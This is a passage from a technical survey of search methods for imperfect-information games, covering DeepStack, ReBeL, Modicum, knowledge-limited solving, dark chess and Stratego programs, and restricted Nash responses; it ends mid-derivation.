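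*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a thought experiment to explain why a public state has a definite value once the ranges are fixed. Suppose two players each receive one of 52 cards, but only a referee sees the cards. On their turn, players announce the probability that they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the card they hold. Everyone can then update both ranges. This game is strategically the same as one in which players see their own cards, but neither player has private information. A position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and it has a value just as a chess position does.

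The ranges have to cover the whole public state, because changing the probability of one position can change the value of any other position in that state. In *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) proved that these ranges are sufficient and that, in general, less information is not enough.

At exactly q = 2/3, every reply by player 2 is equally good. If player 2 picks heads with probability r, heads is worth r to player 1 and tails is worth 2(1 − r). Correct values for information sets therefore need not be unique, a point Kovařík and colleagues make with ordinary matching pennies. This could matter for a neural network, which tends to average conflicting training examples. Kovařík and colleagues left open whether an average of correct value functions is always correct, but saw no harm from averaging in practice.

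A more serious problem arises with choices that players never make under the current strategy. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game that starts as matching pennies, with a slightly larger prize for two heads. Player 1 can then either do nothing or hand over 1,000 points. Suppose the value function is calculated as if player 1 will do nothing after any choice that players might make under the current strategy, but will hand over the points after a choice they never make. Its values are correct for everything that happens under that strategy. But after one round of CFR, player 1 picks only heads and player 2 picks only tails. Player 1 then loses a point every time, but never switches to tails because the function gives that choice a value of −999.

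CFR therefore needs values that are also correct at information sets a player could have reached by choosing differently. With such values, depth-limited CFR approaches an equilibrium. One way to get them is to solve the rest of the game for the given ranges, then replace each player's strategy with a best response wherever that player's own range is zero.

### DeepStack and continual re-solving

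DeepStack, completed in 2016, was built around a range-based value function. It has no blueprint. Between decisions it stores only its own range and, for every hand the opponent might hold, a counterfactual value. Moravčík and colleagues call its method continual re-solving:

1. At the start of a hand, DeepStack's range is uniform. A search from the opening position supplies the opponent's value for each hand.
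2. When DeepStack has to act, it builds a gadget game for the current public state from its range and the opponent's stored values. In the first two betting rounds, the search stops at the end of the round. After that it continues to the end of the game. It considers folding, calling, betting everything and a few other bet sizes, which leaves about ten million decision points.
3. It runs 1,000 or 2,000 rounds of CFR. In every round, the players' current strategies produce new ranges at the depth limit. A neural network takes these ranges, the shared cards and the size of the pot, and returns a counterfactual value for every hand of each player.
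4. DeepStack draws an action from the average strategy and discards the strategy.
5. It updates what it stores. After its own action, it adjusts its range by Bayes' rule and keeps the opponent's values that the search computed for that action. After a new shared card, it removes impossible hands from its range and keeps the values computed for that card. After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

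The last rule works because the stored values already allow for the opponent's best action. If the opponent chose a worse one, DeepStack only has to keep the opponent from earning more than the better action would have earned. This has the same effect as counting a gift at that decision. DeepStack also never has to translate an unfamiliar bet into a familiar one, since the next search starts from the actual pot.

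If the network's error is below ε and every search runs T rounds of CFR, then

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Longer searches shrink only the second term, so an inaccurate network limits the quality of play however long the program thinks. Errors also accumulate, because each search starts from values that the previous one estimated. After d re-solves, the bound that Moravčík and colleagues prove is

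(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε,

where k and j are again constants.

DeepStack does not meet the conditions of this theorem. It considers only a few bet sizes, which is enough on its own to make the theorem inapplicable. It also stores the values the opponent achieved during the search, not the higher values a best response would achieve. When it is first to act in a betting round, it speeds up the search by dealing the opponent a hand from an estimated range 90% of the time, without the option to stop. If the estimate is wrong, the gadget's protection no longer holds.

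Evidence that DeepStack is hard to exploit therefore has to come from tests. Moravčík and colleagues used local best response, a program that is given its opponent's action probabilities, uses them to track the opponent's range, and picks the action that would be best if nobody bet again. It beat the abstraction-based programs by more than 3,000 mbb/g but lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb/g in every setting they tried. That rules out flaws as crude as those of the older programs, but a more thorough search might still find others.

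Most of DeepStack's computation took place before play. To train the network for the third betting round, the team solved ten million random situations, which took more than 175 years of processor-core time. To train a second network, they solved a million situations from the second round, using the first network at the depth limit. This took half a year of graphics-processor time. During play, DeepStack needed only one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080, and took an average of three seconds per action, compared with 15 for its human opponents.

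Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won 492 mbb/g. After a statistical correction for luck, the estimate was 486, with a 95% margin of error of 40. Only eleven players completed the 3,000 hands asked of them. DeepStack beat those eleven by an estimated 394 mbb/g, and its lead was statistically significant against all but one. Brown, Sandholm and Amos note that these professionals were not specialists in the two-player game and that DeepStack had not beaten any earlier top program.

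Parts of continual re-solving relied on features of poker, where every action is public and the players take turns. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2019) extended it to any two-player zero-sum game. In some versions of chess with hidden pieces, for example, a player may move several times before the other learns anything. The program therefore keeps its strategy for the current public state, and searches again only when it reaches a public state it has not solved. It also works without a value function, by sampling play to the end of the game. Its exploitability falls in proportion to 1/√T, but in practice it did well only in games where a few samples gave good estimates near the start.

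### Learning values through self-play

Training on random situations is wasteful, and Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues compare it to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. Their program, ReBeL, instead trains on situations that arise in its own searches. It solves a depth-limited subgame with its current network and adds the resulting values to the training data. It then picks a public state at the depth limit, with the ranges from a random round of CFR, and searches again from there, repeating the process until the game ends. It occasionally acts at random so that the training data also includes unusual situations.

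They tested this in a reduced form of hold'em in which nobody bets in the first two rounds. With a network trained by self-play, ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy computed by 125 iterations of CFR on the full game. A network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. But Kovařík and colleagues got good results from random training in Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and a coin-bidding game called oshi-zumo. Those games have at most a few thousand information sets, so random ranges may cover them well enough. DeepStack made random training work in full hold'em by sorting hands into 1,000 groups and using knowledge of poker to choose its random ranges.

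ReBeL also plays safely without a gadget game. It picks one round of CFR at random and assumes that both players are following their strategies from that round. In the coin game, the strategy from some rounds would be "always heads". This is harmless if such rounds come up in the right proportion, because the opponent doesn't know which round the program picked and so faces the average of them all, which is close to the equilibrium. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues proved that ReBeL approximates an equilibrium this way if its value network is accurate.

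In 2020, ReBeL won 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four specialists Libratus beat. The standard deviation of that estimate was 69 mbb/g. ReBeL averaged under two seconds per hand, but generating its training data took up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each.

*Student of Games* extended the combination of search and self-play to games with and without hidden information. A single algorithm played chess and Go strongly, beat the best openly available program at no-limit hold'em, and beat the best earlier program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden fugitive. *Student of Games* also proved that the algorithm approaches perfect play as computing time and network capacity increase.

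### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown, Sandholm and Amos proposed a remedy that does not need ranges as input. At the depth limit, the opponent chooses one of several complete strategies for the rest of the game. Each choice gives the position a different value, so they call such positions multi-valued states. The opponent must make the same choice in all positions it cannot tell apart.

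Letting player 2 choose between "always heads" and "always tails" at the depth limit restores the equilibrium in the coin game. If player 1 picks heads with probability q, player 2 loses an average of q with "always heads" and 2(1 − q) with "always tails". Player 2 chooses the smaller loss, so player 1 does best when the two are equal, at q = 2/3.

They need not be these two. If a continuation picks heads with probability r, player 1 earns

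rq + 2(1 − r)(1 − q),

which rises with q when r is above 2/3 and falls when r is below it. Any pair with one continuation on each side of 2/3, such as 90% and 50% heads, therefore leads player 1 to q = 2/3. A pair on the same side does not. If player 2 can choose only between 90% and 70% heads, "always heads" looks best for player 1, since neither continuation punishes it. The opponent's options must include a good answer to each mistake the searching player might make.

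Brown, Sandholm and Amos proved that the method is exact under strong conditions. Player 1 must have played an equilibrium strategy up to this point, and the values at the depth limit must assume that player 1 continues to play it. The opponent must be able to choose any pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. If the search starts partway through the game, the program also needs the opponent's best-response values at the top of the subgame, as in a gadget game. Under these conditions, player 1 cannot do better than its equilibrium strategy inside the subgame, because the opponent is free to respond to any change.

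No program can meet these conditions in a large game. In practice, programs take player 1's continuation from a blueprint and give the opponent a handful of options. The opponent chooses separately at each information set, so even a few options allow many combinations. Ten options at each of 100 information sets make 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos created the options in two ways. The simpler one distorts the opponent's blueprint, for example by multiplying every probability of folding by ten and rescaling. The other starts with a list containing only the blueprint. It solves the depth-limited game, computes an approximate best response to the solution, adds that response to the list and repeats.

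They measured the effect in flop hold'em with the same kind of test as for nested solving, using a three-quarter-pot bet missing from the abstraction. With one continuation at the depth limit, the search was more exploitable than action translation. A few more continuations made it much less exploitable, and with 16 it was nearly as hard to exploit as a strategy that had included the bet from the start. Searching to the end of the game would have required a subgame about 10,000 times larger.

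The same team built Modicum, a program for full no-limit hold'em, in 2018. Its blueprint took 700 core hours to compute, and it played on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, averaging 20 seconds per hand. It gave the opponent ten options at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second. Modicum played against Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, which won the annual computer poker competition in 2016 and 2018 respectively. Neither searched during play, but computing their strategies had taken about two million core hours for Baby Tartanian8 and 250,000 for Slumbot. The table shows Modicum's winnings in mbb/g with 95% margins of error.

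| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, searching at all produced most of the improvement, but Modicum won only with the extra continuations. The Slumbot results suggest the same pattern, although the margins for the two kinds of search overlap. Modicum's wins were small, and it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 mbb/g when the second-round values came from a neural network instead of simulated play.

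### Portfolios for both players

In Modicum's searches, only the opponent chooses a strategy at the depth limit, while the searching player must follow its blueprint. If the blueprint is weak there, the search may become too cautious, because it assumes that the opponent will punish mistakes the program could still avoid. Kovařík and colleagues observed that both players can choose, each from a portfolio, which is a short list of complete strategies for the rest of the game.

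Milec and colleagues call the result a matrix-valued state. If the search stops at position h, and the players choose π₁ and π₂ from their portfolios, player 1 receives

M_h(π₁, π₂) = player 1's expected payoff from h when the players continue with π₁ and π₂.

The position becomes a payoff table with a row for each strategy in player 1's portfolio and a column for each in player 2's. The players choose at the same time, and neither knows more about h than in the real game. In the coin game, player 1 has no decisions left after the depth limit, so each table has a single row, (1, 0) after heads and (0, 2) after tails. Together, the two rows form the payoff table of the whole game.

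The solution is exact if both portfolios contain every pure strategy for the rest of the game, because the players then have all their original options. Kovařík and colleagues give a weaker condition. Player 1's portfolio may contain just the blueprint, as long as player 2's contains every pure strategy that is not dominated, meaning not clearly inferior to some other strategy. Player 1's solution above the depth limit can then be completed into a full strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint. If the blueprint is an equilibrium strategy for the whole game, the completed strategy is an exact equilibrium strategy too.

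This condition is hard to use, as Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge. A program can rarely find the later part of an equilibrium without also finding the earlier part, and once it has both, it has no need to search. They treat the theorem as a guide to designing portfolios. Roughly speaking, a player can do only as well as the best strategy in its own portfolio, and will avoid only the mistakes that the other player can punish with a strategy in their own portfolio. If the portfolios are small, the resulting strategy could in principle be highly exploitable.

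Portfolios have still been useful outside Modicum. Pluribus used them to beat elite players at poker with more than two players. Replacing the opponent's portfolio with an opponent model also lets a search exploit mistakes the opponent makes beyond the depth limit.

### Costs and guarantees compared

Brown, Sandholm and Amos compared their method with DeepStack's in detail. The table combines their figures for no-limit hold'em with the guarantees described above.

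| | Range-based value function | Portfolio for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Over 1,000,000 core hours (DeepStack) | Under 1,000 core hours (Modicum) |
| Network input and output | Over 2,000 numbers in, over 1,000 out | 34 numbers in, 4 out |
| Evaluations during a search | Again whenever the strategies change, about 500 times | Once per position |
| Cost of greater precision | No increase during play | Grows with the number of continuations |
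| Needs a good blueprint | No | Yes |
| Guarantee | Exploitability bounded by network error and search time | Exact only with complete portfolios and suitable continuations |

Preparing portfolios takes less computation because the program only needs to learn how a few strategies fare against one blueprint. A range-based network has to learn the result of equilibrium play for every possible pair of ranges, and in large games, computing an equilibrium takes roughly 1,000 times as long as computing a best response. Portfolios also work with versions of CFR that sample a small part of the game in each round. These versions may change the strategy millions of times in one search, which is far too often to run a range-based network after every change.

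However, the advantage depends on already having a good blueprint. Two years after Modicum, the ReBeL paper, which also had Noam Brown as first author, returned to range-based values. A portfolio's strategies have to be strong without search, whereas ReBeL's network and search improve each other during training. ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/g, compared with Modicum's 11, but used far more computing power. Against Baby Tartanian8, the two programs' results were too close to separate.

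Range-based networks are also hard to use in games with more hidden information than poker. Their input grows in proportion to the number of information sets in a public state, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues consider unworkable in games where the players have little common knowledge.

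## What can be done when the hidden possibilities are too many to list?

The gadget games start from every position in the public state. This is feasible in two-player hold'em because there are only about 1.6 million ways to deal two private cards to each player. Programs can also use the structure of poker so that the work grows with the number of hands one player might hold, about a thousand, instead of the number of pairs of hands.

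Other games have far more hidden possibilities. In dark chess, also called fog-of-war chess, players see only the squares to which their pieces can move. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) calculates that a player's information set often contains a million positions and can contain a billion. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks on a board. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements at more than 10³³.

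A search with the usual guarantees has to cover more than the player's own information set, because the best move depends on what the opponent believes, which depends on what the opponent thinks the player believes, and so on. The search has to include every position linked to the current one by such a chain. These positions form the common-knowledge set, which in poker is the same as the public state. In dark chess it can contain 10¹⁸ positions, and two boards that look unrelated after two moves each can be connected by nine steps of this reasoning.

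### Keeping only the nearby positions

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) proposes cutting the chain short and illustrates the idea with an extended version of matching pennies. Chance picks a number from 1 to 100. Player 1 learns only that the number is in a small group, such as {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Player 2 learns the same about different groups, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on. Both then pick heads or tails, and the prizes depend on the number.

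Suppose player 1 knows the number is 2 or 3. If it is 3, player 2 thinks it could be 4. If it were 4, player 1 would think it could be 5. The chain runs through all 100 numbers, so a common-knowledge search has to solve the whole game.

Knowledge-limited subgame solving, in its simplest form, changes player 1's strategy only at the current information set and those that can follow it. Everywhere else, player 1 keeps to the blueprint. This has two consequences in the example:

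- The numbers from 5 upwards drop out, because nothing player 1 changes can affect player 2's best reply there.
- The numbers 1 and 4 still matter, because player 2 cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. But player 1's strategy at 1 and 4 is fixed, so the program can work out in advance what each of player 2's choices earns there and add it as a lump sum.

Only the numbers 2 and 3 remain to be searched. The program then builds one of the usual gadgets on top of them.

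### What happens to safety

This saving means giving up the safety guarantee. Suppose player 1 sees a random number from 1 to 100 and player 2 does not. They then play ordinary matching pennies, which player 2 wins if the coins match. The number doesn't affect who wins, and player 1's blueprint picks heads 52% of the time whatever the number is. Player 2 can therefore win 52% of games by always picking heads.

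Player 1 sees the number 37 and searches, treating its play at the other 99 numbers as fixed. It picks heads too often at those numbers, so the best correction is to pick tails every time at 37. The same reasoning applies at every other number, so player 1 always picks tails and player 2 can win every game.

Zhang and Sandholm checked how often this overcorrection happens in practice. They weakened their blueprints by spreading a quarter of the probability evenly over all actions, then searched at every information set. The table gives some of the results, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

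| Game | Exploitability of blueprint | After knowledge-limited search |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, random prize order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Liar's dice, five-sided die | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Matching pennies with 100 numbers | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

Exploitability fell in every standard game tested. It rose only in the extended matching pennies game, where it became more than seven times as high.

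They also proved that search is safe again under certain conditions. A program can play its blueprint in the current game and save the search result for later games, so that each search accounts for earlier corrections. In the 52% example, heads and tails balance after corrections at four different numbers, and later searches have nothing left to correct. But the program has to store every solution, and a search never improves play in the game that prompted it.

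A program can also limit its searches to information sets that it selects randomly before play, never selecting two that the opponent might confuse with each other. In the 52% example, player 2 knows nothing about the number, so player 1 may search at only one number in 100. In the game with overlapping pairs, player 1 may search at every second information set.

If the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium strategy, the program can search everywhere and keep a weaker kind of protection: an opponent can profit only by leaving equilibrium play, which makes the opponent exploitable too. Zhang and Sandholm call the result an affine equilibrium, because it is a combination of equilibrium strategies whose weights add up to one but may be negative. A blueprint that is only close to an equilibrium strategy is not enough, since the 52% blueprint is close to one and search still ruins it.

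*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) modifies the knowledge-limited method and proves that the new version is safe. For still larger games, the paper proposes opponent-limited search, which also restricts how the opponent can reach the subgame and what the opponent can do there. This method keeps only "some safety in the limit". Both methods were orders of magnitude faster than common-knowledge search in medium-sized poker games. Opponent-limited search also improved play in a two-player version of Mahjong that is too large for common-knowledge methods.

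### A program for dark chess

Zhang and Sandholm's first dark chess program, from 2021, had no blueprint, because even a rough strategy for the whole game was too hard to compute. It used knowledge-limited search to a limited depth and scored the positions at that depth with Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess. Giving each position a single score is unsound in a game of hidden information, but Zhang and Sandholm expected it to work well enough in dark chess, where the number of pieces each side has left matters most. The program lost 9–1 to the highest-rated human player.

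Its successor, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has observed, usually up to a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them for each search. A move then proceeds as follows:

1. Obscuro adds the sampled positions to the game tree left over from its previous move. It removes any position that the player knows the opponent knows the player has ruled out.
2. It computes an approximate equilibrium of this tree with a variant of CFR+.
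3. It extends the tree from a position that one player's current strategy makes likely, while the other player also tries out less promising moves. Stockfish scores the new positions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until time runs out, then picks at random among at most three of the most probable moves.

The 2021 method kept the player's strategy fixed outside its own information set. Obscuro recomputes it at every position left in the tree, and scored 58% against a version of itself without this change. Limiting the random choice of moves mattered more, as Obscuro scored 70% against a version that randomised freely. Obscuro depends heavily on Stockfish. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's scores with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the program scored only 18% against the full version. It still scored 55% against the 2021 program, so the better search was an advantage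 even with a crude evaluation.

Obscuro scored 85% against the 2021 program over 1,000 games. It won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength, and in 2024 it beat the top-ranked player 16–4. It ran on ordinary consumer hardware. There is no proof that it is hard to exploit, since the positions it removes could matter. The top player had only one night, between the two days of the match, to study its games for weaknesses.

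### Search as one more step of training

Obscuro still has to list every position in its own information set, which is impossible in Stratego. Stratego programs instead rely on a policy network, a neural network that takes what a player has seen and returns a probability for each action. In policy-gradient training, the network plays against itself, and each update shifts its probabilities slightly towards actions that led to better results.

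Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, treat search as one more such step, applied only to the decision at hand. The program samples hidden positions with the probabilities they would have if both players had followed the blueprint. From these positions it tries each legal action, lets the blueprint play both sides to the end, and averages the results. If Q(a) is the average for action a, the new strategy is

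new probability of a ∝ [π(a) × e^(sQ(a)) × ρ(a)^(sα)]^(1/(1 + sα)).

Here π(a) is the blueprint's probability for the action and s is the step size. The reference strategy ρ might choose evenly among all actions, and α sets how strongly ρ pulls the new strategy toward itself. Without this pull, repeated steps in a zero-sum game tend to cycle. Sokota and colleagues call the search update-equivalent to training because, with enough samples, it plays exactly what another round of training would have produced at that information set. The method does not consider what the player would have done with other hidden information, so the computation it needs does not grow with the size of the public state.

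A single step can make a strategy worse. Suppose both players' blueprints in the coin game pick heads half the time. Then Q is 0.5 for heads and 1 for tails. If s and α are both 1 and the reference strategy picks heads and tails equally often, player 1's probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.44, and the exploitability of its strategy rises from 0.17 to 0.23. In training, player 2 would also update, moving towards heads, and later steps would reverse player 1's shift, but search stops after the first step.

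Sokota and colleagues proved that a small enough step never lowers the expected score in fully cooperative games. For zero-sum games, their evidence is experimental. They tested two small board games with hidden moves, starting from a blueprint that moved at random and sampling only ten positions per search. On a scale from 0 to 100, exploitability fell from 74 to 50 in Dark Hex and from 78 to 50 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. They estimated these figures by training an opponent, so a perfect opponent might win more.

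### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built, uses this kind of search. The team first trained a policy network by self-play, then trained a second network on games played with that policy to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. This belief network generates plausible arrangements one piece at a time, so the program never needs to list them all. For each decision in its matches, Ataraxos spent about 1.3 seconds simulating 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves.

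In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost one and drew four. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the world championship. The match with Niemeijer also partly tested whether the program could be exploited, because he had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that it would not adapt to him. DeepNash, an earlier program from DeepMind, won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 championship, but lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost at least $3 million to train, while Ataraxos cost less than $8,000.

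Most of Ataraxos's strength comes from training. Its policy network alone had a rating of 2095 on the Elo scale used in chess, and search raised this to 2218, a difference that corresponds to a score of about 67%. In Barrage Stratego, which gives each player eight pieces, Niemeijer lost 26–21 to the network alone and 31–14 to the network with search. Self-play training was also enough for the program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) to beat the two strongest human players of that online strategy game 189–67 and 32–18.

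Ataraxos's search includes a penalty for moving away from the policy network's own choices. Without this penalty, its rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search, because the search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents did not share. The search also takes only one step, which limits how much it can improve the strategy, however long it runs.

### A gadget game that exists only as samples

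In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (August 2026), Kubicek and colleagues take many training steps during play instead of one. They also bring back the re-solving gadget, without ever building the game tree it belongs to. Their program copies the blueprint's network and creates a small temporary network for the opponent's choice between stopping and continuing. It then repeats these steps until time runs out:

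1. A belief model supplies a position at the top of the subgame.
2. The copied network plays both sides from there to the end of the game.
3. The result gives an estimate of what the opponent earns by continuing. For stopping, the blueprint's value network estimates what the opponent would earn if both players followed the blueprint.
4. The program uses the two numbers to train the temporary network, so that it learns when the opponent should stop.
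5. It trains the copied network on the same game, with the size of the change multiplied by the current probability of continuing.

The last step corrects for continuing every sampled game, even where the opponent would have stopped. Max-margin solving would be harder to imitate this way, because the opponent first chooses among all its information sets, and in a large game the program does not know how many there are.

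The belief model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Given an information set or a public state, it generates a sequence of actions, including chance events, that could have led there. For the gadget, its output must not depend on how likely the opponent was to make its earlier choices, but that likelihood affects how often each sequence appears in the training games. Kubicek and colleagues correct for this by dividing each example's weight by the probability of the opponent's actions. If player 2 picks heads 80% of the time in the coin game, each example of heads gets a weight of 1/0.8 and each example of tails gets 1/0.2, so heads and tails count equally overall. The belief model also keeps training during play, because each search changes the strategy that later positions depend on.

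### How a fixed reference strategy limits the damage

Kubicek and colleagues also studied unsafe solving with a penalty. Each player maximises

expected payoff − η × KL(new strategy, reference strategy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and η sets the strength of the penalty. During ordinary training the reference strategy moves from time to time, so that the players can eventually reach an equilibrium. During search it stays fixed at the blueprint.

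In the coin game, suppose player 1's blueprint is the equilibrium strategy, heads two times in three, but the search assumes that player 2 picks heads 68% of the time. Unsafe solving then switches to "always heads", which has an exploitability of 0.67. With a penalty of η = 0.2, player 1 picks heads only 71% of the time, and the exploitability is about 0.09. If the reference strategy were repeatedly updated to the latest solution, player 1 would still eventually play "always heads".

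The general theorem is

exploitability after solving ≤ ε + ‖R‖ × √(4ε/η).

Here ε is the exploitability of the reference strategies, and ‖R‖ is the largest absolute payoff in the game. Both ε and the left-hand side are summed over the two players. The players can gain at most ε in total by moving away from the reference strategies, and each unit of divergence is penalized by η, so the total divergence is at most ε/η. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on how much the probabilities can change, and multiplying by ‖R‖ gives a limit on the change in payoffs.

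In the coin game ‖R‖ is 2. Kubicek and colleagues used η = 0.2 and blueprints with an exploitability below 0.02. With ε = 0.02, the bound is

0.02 + 2 × √(0.08/0.2) ≈ 1.28.

The worst possible pair of strategies in this game has a combined exploitability of 2, so the theorem rules out very little. The bound also falls slowly as the blueprint improves, because it depends on the square root of ε. If ε were a hundred times smaller, at 0.0002, the bound would still be about 0.13.

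The theorem covers solving the whole game with the penalty. It also assumes that a strategy assigns probabilities to complete plans or sequences of actions, whereas the networks choose probabilities separately at each decision. In a subgame with an assumed range for the opponent, the bound applies only inside that subgame, and exploitability in the full game can exceed it. But the ε/η limit on how far the strategy moves also holds in knowledge-limited search, where the usual gadgets need extra conditions to be safe.

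### Results of training during play

In the coin game and rock-paper-scissors, unsafe solving stayed close to equilibrium when the reference strategy was fixed, but drifted towards a highly exploitable strategy when the reference moved. With the gadget, exploitability rose at first because the temporary network starts out random, then settled slightly above the blueprint's.

Kubicek and colleagues next searched at every decision, for up to ten seconds each, in five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and two-by-two Battleships. The gadget helped weak blueprints most, but every other method, including a single update step, also improved the weakest ones.

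The larger tests used ten-card Goofspiel and Battleships on seven-by-seven and ten-by-ten boards. The opponent was a blueprint that got the same time per decision but used it for further general training. In Battleships, training on the current subgame won over 80% of games. Ataraxos's single update step gained much less there and did worse than every other method in all the large games. Unsafe solving often beat the gadget, perhaps because the gadget's weighting slows learning. These matches did not measure exploitability, so they show that the search wins more often but not that it is safe.

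The program also has to restore the blueprint's network after each game. It uses the same network for every decision, and in early experiments, improving play in one subgame made play worse elsewhere.

All the methods in this section aim for equilibrium play, and none uses a model of a particular opponent. Ataraxos samples hidden pieces as if its opponent had played Ataraxos's own strategy, and Obscuro samples evenly from the positions it has not ruled out. Kubicek and colleagues paired each searching program with a blueprint from a separate training run, so that the search could not benefit from access to its opponent's strategy. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that Obscuro could be stronger if it sampled positions using a model of how opponents behave. A program given the opponent's complete strategy could narrow its search further, to the positions in its own information set.

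## How can one exploit a known opponent and limit the risk?

If player 1 has a complete model of the opponent's strategy and the game is small enough to solve as a whole, a program can easily compute a best response to the model. But the model may be wrong, or the opponent may change its strategy.

### Why a best response is brittle

A best response takes the action with the highest expected payoff, however small its lead over the others. In the coin game, suppose the model has player 2 picking heads 67% of the time, barely more than the equilibrium's two-thirds. The best response is still to pick heads every time. It gains about 0.003 per game and has an exploitability of 2/3, the same as the best response to a player who never picks tails. A best response therefore earns less against a better opponent without becoming less risky. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*,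 found this in Leduc hold'em, where the best response to the mildest opponent they plotted was the most exploitable strategy of all, at 3.01 chips per hand.

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured the problem in limit hold'em with seven poker programs. To model a program, they typically watched it play five million hands against a player that called and raised equally often. They counted its actions at each information set of an abstraction and assumed the program would call wherever they had no observations. Then they computed a best response to the model within the abstraction.

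Each best response beat its target, often by a wide margin, but usually lost to the other programs. A60, a failed experiment, was so weak that the best response to it won 2,170 mbb/g, yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60. Even small differences between opponents mattered. S1239 and S1399 differed only in how long the same method had run on the same abstraction. The best response to S1239 won 106 mbb/g against it, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 mbb/g against S1239.

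### The restricted Nash response

One remedy is to limit the possible loss. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) proposed choosing a limit, ε, and playing the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against the model. In the coin game against the 80% heads player, a limit of 0.1 lets player 1 raise the probability of heads from 0.667 to 0.717, which gains 0.02. McCracken and Bowling tested the idea only in rock-paper-scissors, with a limit that changed from game to game. Johanson and colleagues considered it too slow for games of even moderate size.

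Their own method starts from a different question: how likely is the opponent to follow the model? They imagine facing a new version of a familiar program, which plays 75% of its hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. Player 1 should exploit the old habits while preparing for the worst in the other 25%. The restricted Nash response does this by solving a modified game:

1. Before play begins, a hidden chance move picks one of two copies of the game. Player 2 learns which one, but player 1 does not.
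2. With probability p, the players enter a copy in which player 2 has to follow the model.
3. With probability 1 − p, they enter a copy in which player 2 is free to act as it likes.

Player 1 cannot tell the copies apart, so each of its information sets contains positions from both, and it must use the same strategy in both. Player 1's strategy in an equilibrium of the modified game is the restricted Nash response. If p is 0, this is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model. CFR or any other equilibrium solver can find it. Milec and colleagues point out that the solver can store one game tree instead of two by combining the model's probability of reaching each position with the free player's, using weights p and 1 − p.

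The free player 2 knows that player 1 is trying to exploit the model, and responds accordingly. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec and colleagues note that this makes the problem harder than finding a best response to a blend of the model and an ordinary equilibrium strategy. The coin game shows why the blend is a poor substitute. Even if p is only 1%, the blend picks heads slightly more than two-thirds of the time, so the best response to it is already "always heads".

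### A bound on the risk

In the modified game, player 1 meets the model with probability p and otherwise an opponent who does as much damage as possible. If v is the value of the original game, player 1's expected payoff is

p(v + gain) + (1 − p)(v − exploitability) = v + p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability.

An equilibrium strategy of the original game earns at least v here, because it earns at least v against anyone. The restricted Nash response is the best strategy for the modified game, so it must do at least as well. Therefore

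p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability ≥ 0,

which rearranges to

exploitability ≤ gain × p/(1 − p).

Milec and colleagues state this bound and say that, as far as they know, the inventors of the method never did. At p = 0.5, player 1 risks at most as much as it stands to gain. The limit rises to three times the gain at p = 0.75 and nine times at p = 0.9, and at p = 1 there is no limit.

Player 1 can calculate the bound before play because the formula uses the gain against the model. The bound limits losses against every opponent, but player 1 gets the full gain only if the model is right.

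### The jump in the coin game

Take the player who picks heads 80% of the time as the model. If player 1 picks heads with probability q, its expected payoff in the modified game is

p(0.4 + 0.4q) + (1 − p) × the smaller of q and 2(1 − q).

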